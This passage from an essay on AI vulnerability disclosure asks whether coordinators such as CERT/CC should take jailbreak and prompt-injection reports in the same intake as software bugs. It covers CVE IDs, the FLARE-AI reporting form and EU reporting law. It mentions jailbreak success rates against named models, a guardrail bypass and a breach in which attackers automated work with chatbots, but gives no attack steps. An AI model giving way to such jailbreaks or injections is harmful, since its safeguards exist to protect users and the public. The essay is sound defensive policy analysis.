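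That is a good reason to be sparing with CVE IDs for jailbreaks, but NVIDIA goes too far if it means that all models are equally susceptible. In Gray Swan's tests on chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. A company choosing between models could use that information, but dated success rates would be more useful to it than an identifier that marks one model as vulnerable and the other as not.

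Researchers and security teams don't need a CVE ID to get the shared reference that Spring and Householder hoped for, either. CERT/CC's note VU#667211 gave several developers a common reference for two jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues go further and propose a separate list for model flaws, called Common Flaws and Exposures. A new list would take years to build up the tools and habits that make CVE useful. CVE began in 1999, but Cattell and colleagues note that its companion systems for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity weren't established until the mid-2000s.

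Counting how many incidents in OWASP's (2026) round-up for 1 January to 11 April received CVE IDs would not reliably measure the gap, because the round-up isn't a complete list. OWASP's second-quarter edition contains only six selected cases, and OWASP describes the third-quarter edition as a selection too, with CVE references where they exist. Changing one or two cases would change the proportion with CVE IDs a good deal. The choice of cut-off date also affects the count. Claw Times (2026) lists several flaws with CVE IDs that became public within days of the April cut-off, including one in a server management tool with a severity score of 9.8.

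Some incidents also have no obvious flaw to which a CVE ID could be assigned. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* highlights a breach of Mexican government agencies from the early-2026 round-up. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of their work and exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. A CVE ID could identify a bug in the software they broke into, but it wouldn't record their use of chatbots, which is the important part for an AI developer.

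Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners again put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list of risks in August, even though few incidents have been recorded. They may be overrating the risk, or many incidents may go unrecorded because there is no natural place to record them.

### Can finders choose the right door?

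If coordinators ran two processes that took reports separately, finders would have to choose between them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that choosing where to report is already difficult.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6 to 9 |
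| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18 to 20 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 |
| FLARE-AI, for comparison | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 |

Someone who gets ChatGPT to write malicious software could reasonably call it a vulnerability or a safety incident, and OpenAI has a different form for each. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers didn't know about the developers' forms, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Several had approached Longpre and colleagues with a flaw that affected more than one developer, mainly to ask where to send it.

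Labelling the two reporting channels more clearly wouldn't solve all of this. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that reporters could tell whether training data, user feedback or a system prompt had caused a problem, especially in a closed system. If reporters must choose between "software" and "model", they have to classify the problem before anyone has triaged it.

The consultation covered 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, but only four came from the coordinating bodies CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The consultation is therefore better evidence about the difficulties of reporting than about what analysts need. Reporters asked for short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act.

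FLARE-AI is mostly designed to suit reporters. It has six required fields, compared with CERT/CC's 13, so people who would otherwise have given up may submit reports, but some of those reports will lack detail. For instance, a reporter can leave out how many jailbreak attempts failed. The analyst then has to write back and ask, which is difficult if the report is anonymous.

Nobody yet knows whether the exchange is worthwhile. Longpre and colleagues haven't measured FLARE-AI's effect on the number of reports, the speed of triage or the quality of coordination, and leave all three to future research. They did have security researchers file real flaws through early versions. Those tests made the form easier to fill in by revealing confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they couldn't show what happens when hundreds of reports arrive at CERT/CC.

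### Who has the skills to judge a report?

The difference in skills makes a stronger case for two processes. An analyst who can trace a memory error in a GPU driver may be unable to tell whether a hiring model's results reflect bias or an unlucky sample. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which apply an intricate rulebook to many different social groups. An outsider could submit examples that look damning but reflect only the normal error rate, or the company could dismiss a valid complaint using statistics that nobody else can check.

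But the skills needed don't divide neatly between infrastructure and model behaviour. CERT/CC warns that AI systems run on GPUs and other specialised chips that many vulnerability analysts don't know well, and that the tools for examining them are weaker than those for ordinary computers. A web security analyst would need help with both the GPU flaw LeftoverLocals and a jailbreak, while some prompt injection reports mainly require an understanding of web links and permissions.

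CERT/CC's arrangement with AISIRT deals with this by offering both kinds of expert through a single point of contact. McIlvenny expects change on both sides, and wants AI researchers to learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed". A national CSIRT with only a handful of analysts can't copy CERT/CC's arrangement, but it could keep a list of outside specialists, or pass the model part of a case to a larger coordinator while still managing the case itself.

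Software bugs and model-behaviour flaws require different skills to triage, which is a reason for coordinators to assign the reports to different people, as they already do for other technologies. It is a weaker reason to make finders send the reports to different organisations.

### What gets lost between queues

Separate queues work worst for reports that combine a software bug with a model flaw, because the software team and the model team may each see only half of the attack. Linking the cases prevents this only if someone has seen both halves.

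A report can also go no further than its first recipient. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw. Eight of the 12 systems they surveyed have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has already made the flaw public or is about to. Without that information, a coordinator could spend weeks negotiating an embargo on a flaw that is already on social media.

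In a single queue, though, code bugs may crowd out jailbreaks. A coordinator could protect model-behaviour reports without opening a second intake channel by setting aside some staff time for them each week and reviewing the ones it declined.

Sending each report to many recipients can also make the response harder to coordinate. If a finder uses FLARE-AI to notify five developers, CERT/CC and two databases, several of them may start separate investigations, and each may assume that another is setting the publication date. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with only small differences in the prompt could flood the system. The researchers suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, since an exact text match would miss most duplicates. Recipients of a widely shared report would benefit from establishing early who is leading the case.

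All this favours one intake point and one case record, with different specialists and different standards for closing each part. This arrangement doesn't require a CVE ID for every model flaw, so a coordinator could accept much of NVIDIA's argument about identifiers and still take reports of these flaws.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because a coordinator may not be able to hold the evidence lawfully. Child safety organisations suggested sending the prompts and images to bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and sending FLARE-AI a report that leaves them out but names the affected model. Longpre and colleagues chose to block the whole report. This is safer for everyone who would handle the report, but a coordinator may then never learn about the model's flaw.

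### How EU law divides the work

European law already requires companies to send different reports to different authorities, though it divides the reports in another way. A finder can still choose to contact a coordinator.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of hardware and software must tell a designated national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The Act set this duty to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements to start on 11 December 2027.

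Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty may start later. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

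Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on exploitation, and reporting under the AI Act depends on harm. Neither depends on whether the fault lies in the software or in the model, so the legal criteria are closer to FLARE-AI's opening questions than to the two sorting tests. If an attacker used a bug in an inference server to alter a hospital's diagnostic system and a patient died, the companies involved might have to report under both laws. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would probably not have to be reported under either law.

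Other duties can overlap with these. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that organisations covered by NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, or by DORA, its law for the financial sector, may already have to report AI incidents that disrupt essential services or computer systems. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form regulators require.

Coordinators need to know about these deadlines even though they don't have to meet them. If a finder's report contains evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, the coordinator's message to the manufacturer could start the manufacturer's 24-hour deadline. An analyst who first spends a week deciding whether the case is about software or a model delays the warning for everyone.

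### What other national coordinators do

Several organisations can share a single process, as they do in Japan. The Information-technology Promotion Agency receives vulnerability reports, the coordinator JPCERT/CC contacts the vendors, and the two publish the results together in Japan Vulnerability Notes. This division of work is unrelated to AI. CERT/CC considers Japan's database, like its own and the CVE list, heavily biased towards traditional computers. It reports that database operators were discussing or already working on wider coverage, including AI, but it expects the gap in coverage to last for some time.

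China gives the state a larger role. Rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules cover hardware and software products, so they apply more clearly to a GPU leak or an inference-server bug than to a jailbreak.

Spain's INCIBE is the clearest example of a national body using one process for both kinds of flaw, because it covered the Millie guardrail bypass and an ordinary access-control bug in one notice. ThaiCERT likewise used an ordinary security notice for SearchLeak.

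These notices show only the reports that national teams accepted, so readers cannot tell from them whether a team rejected every pure jailbreak report or never received one.
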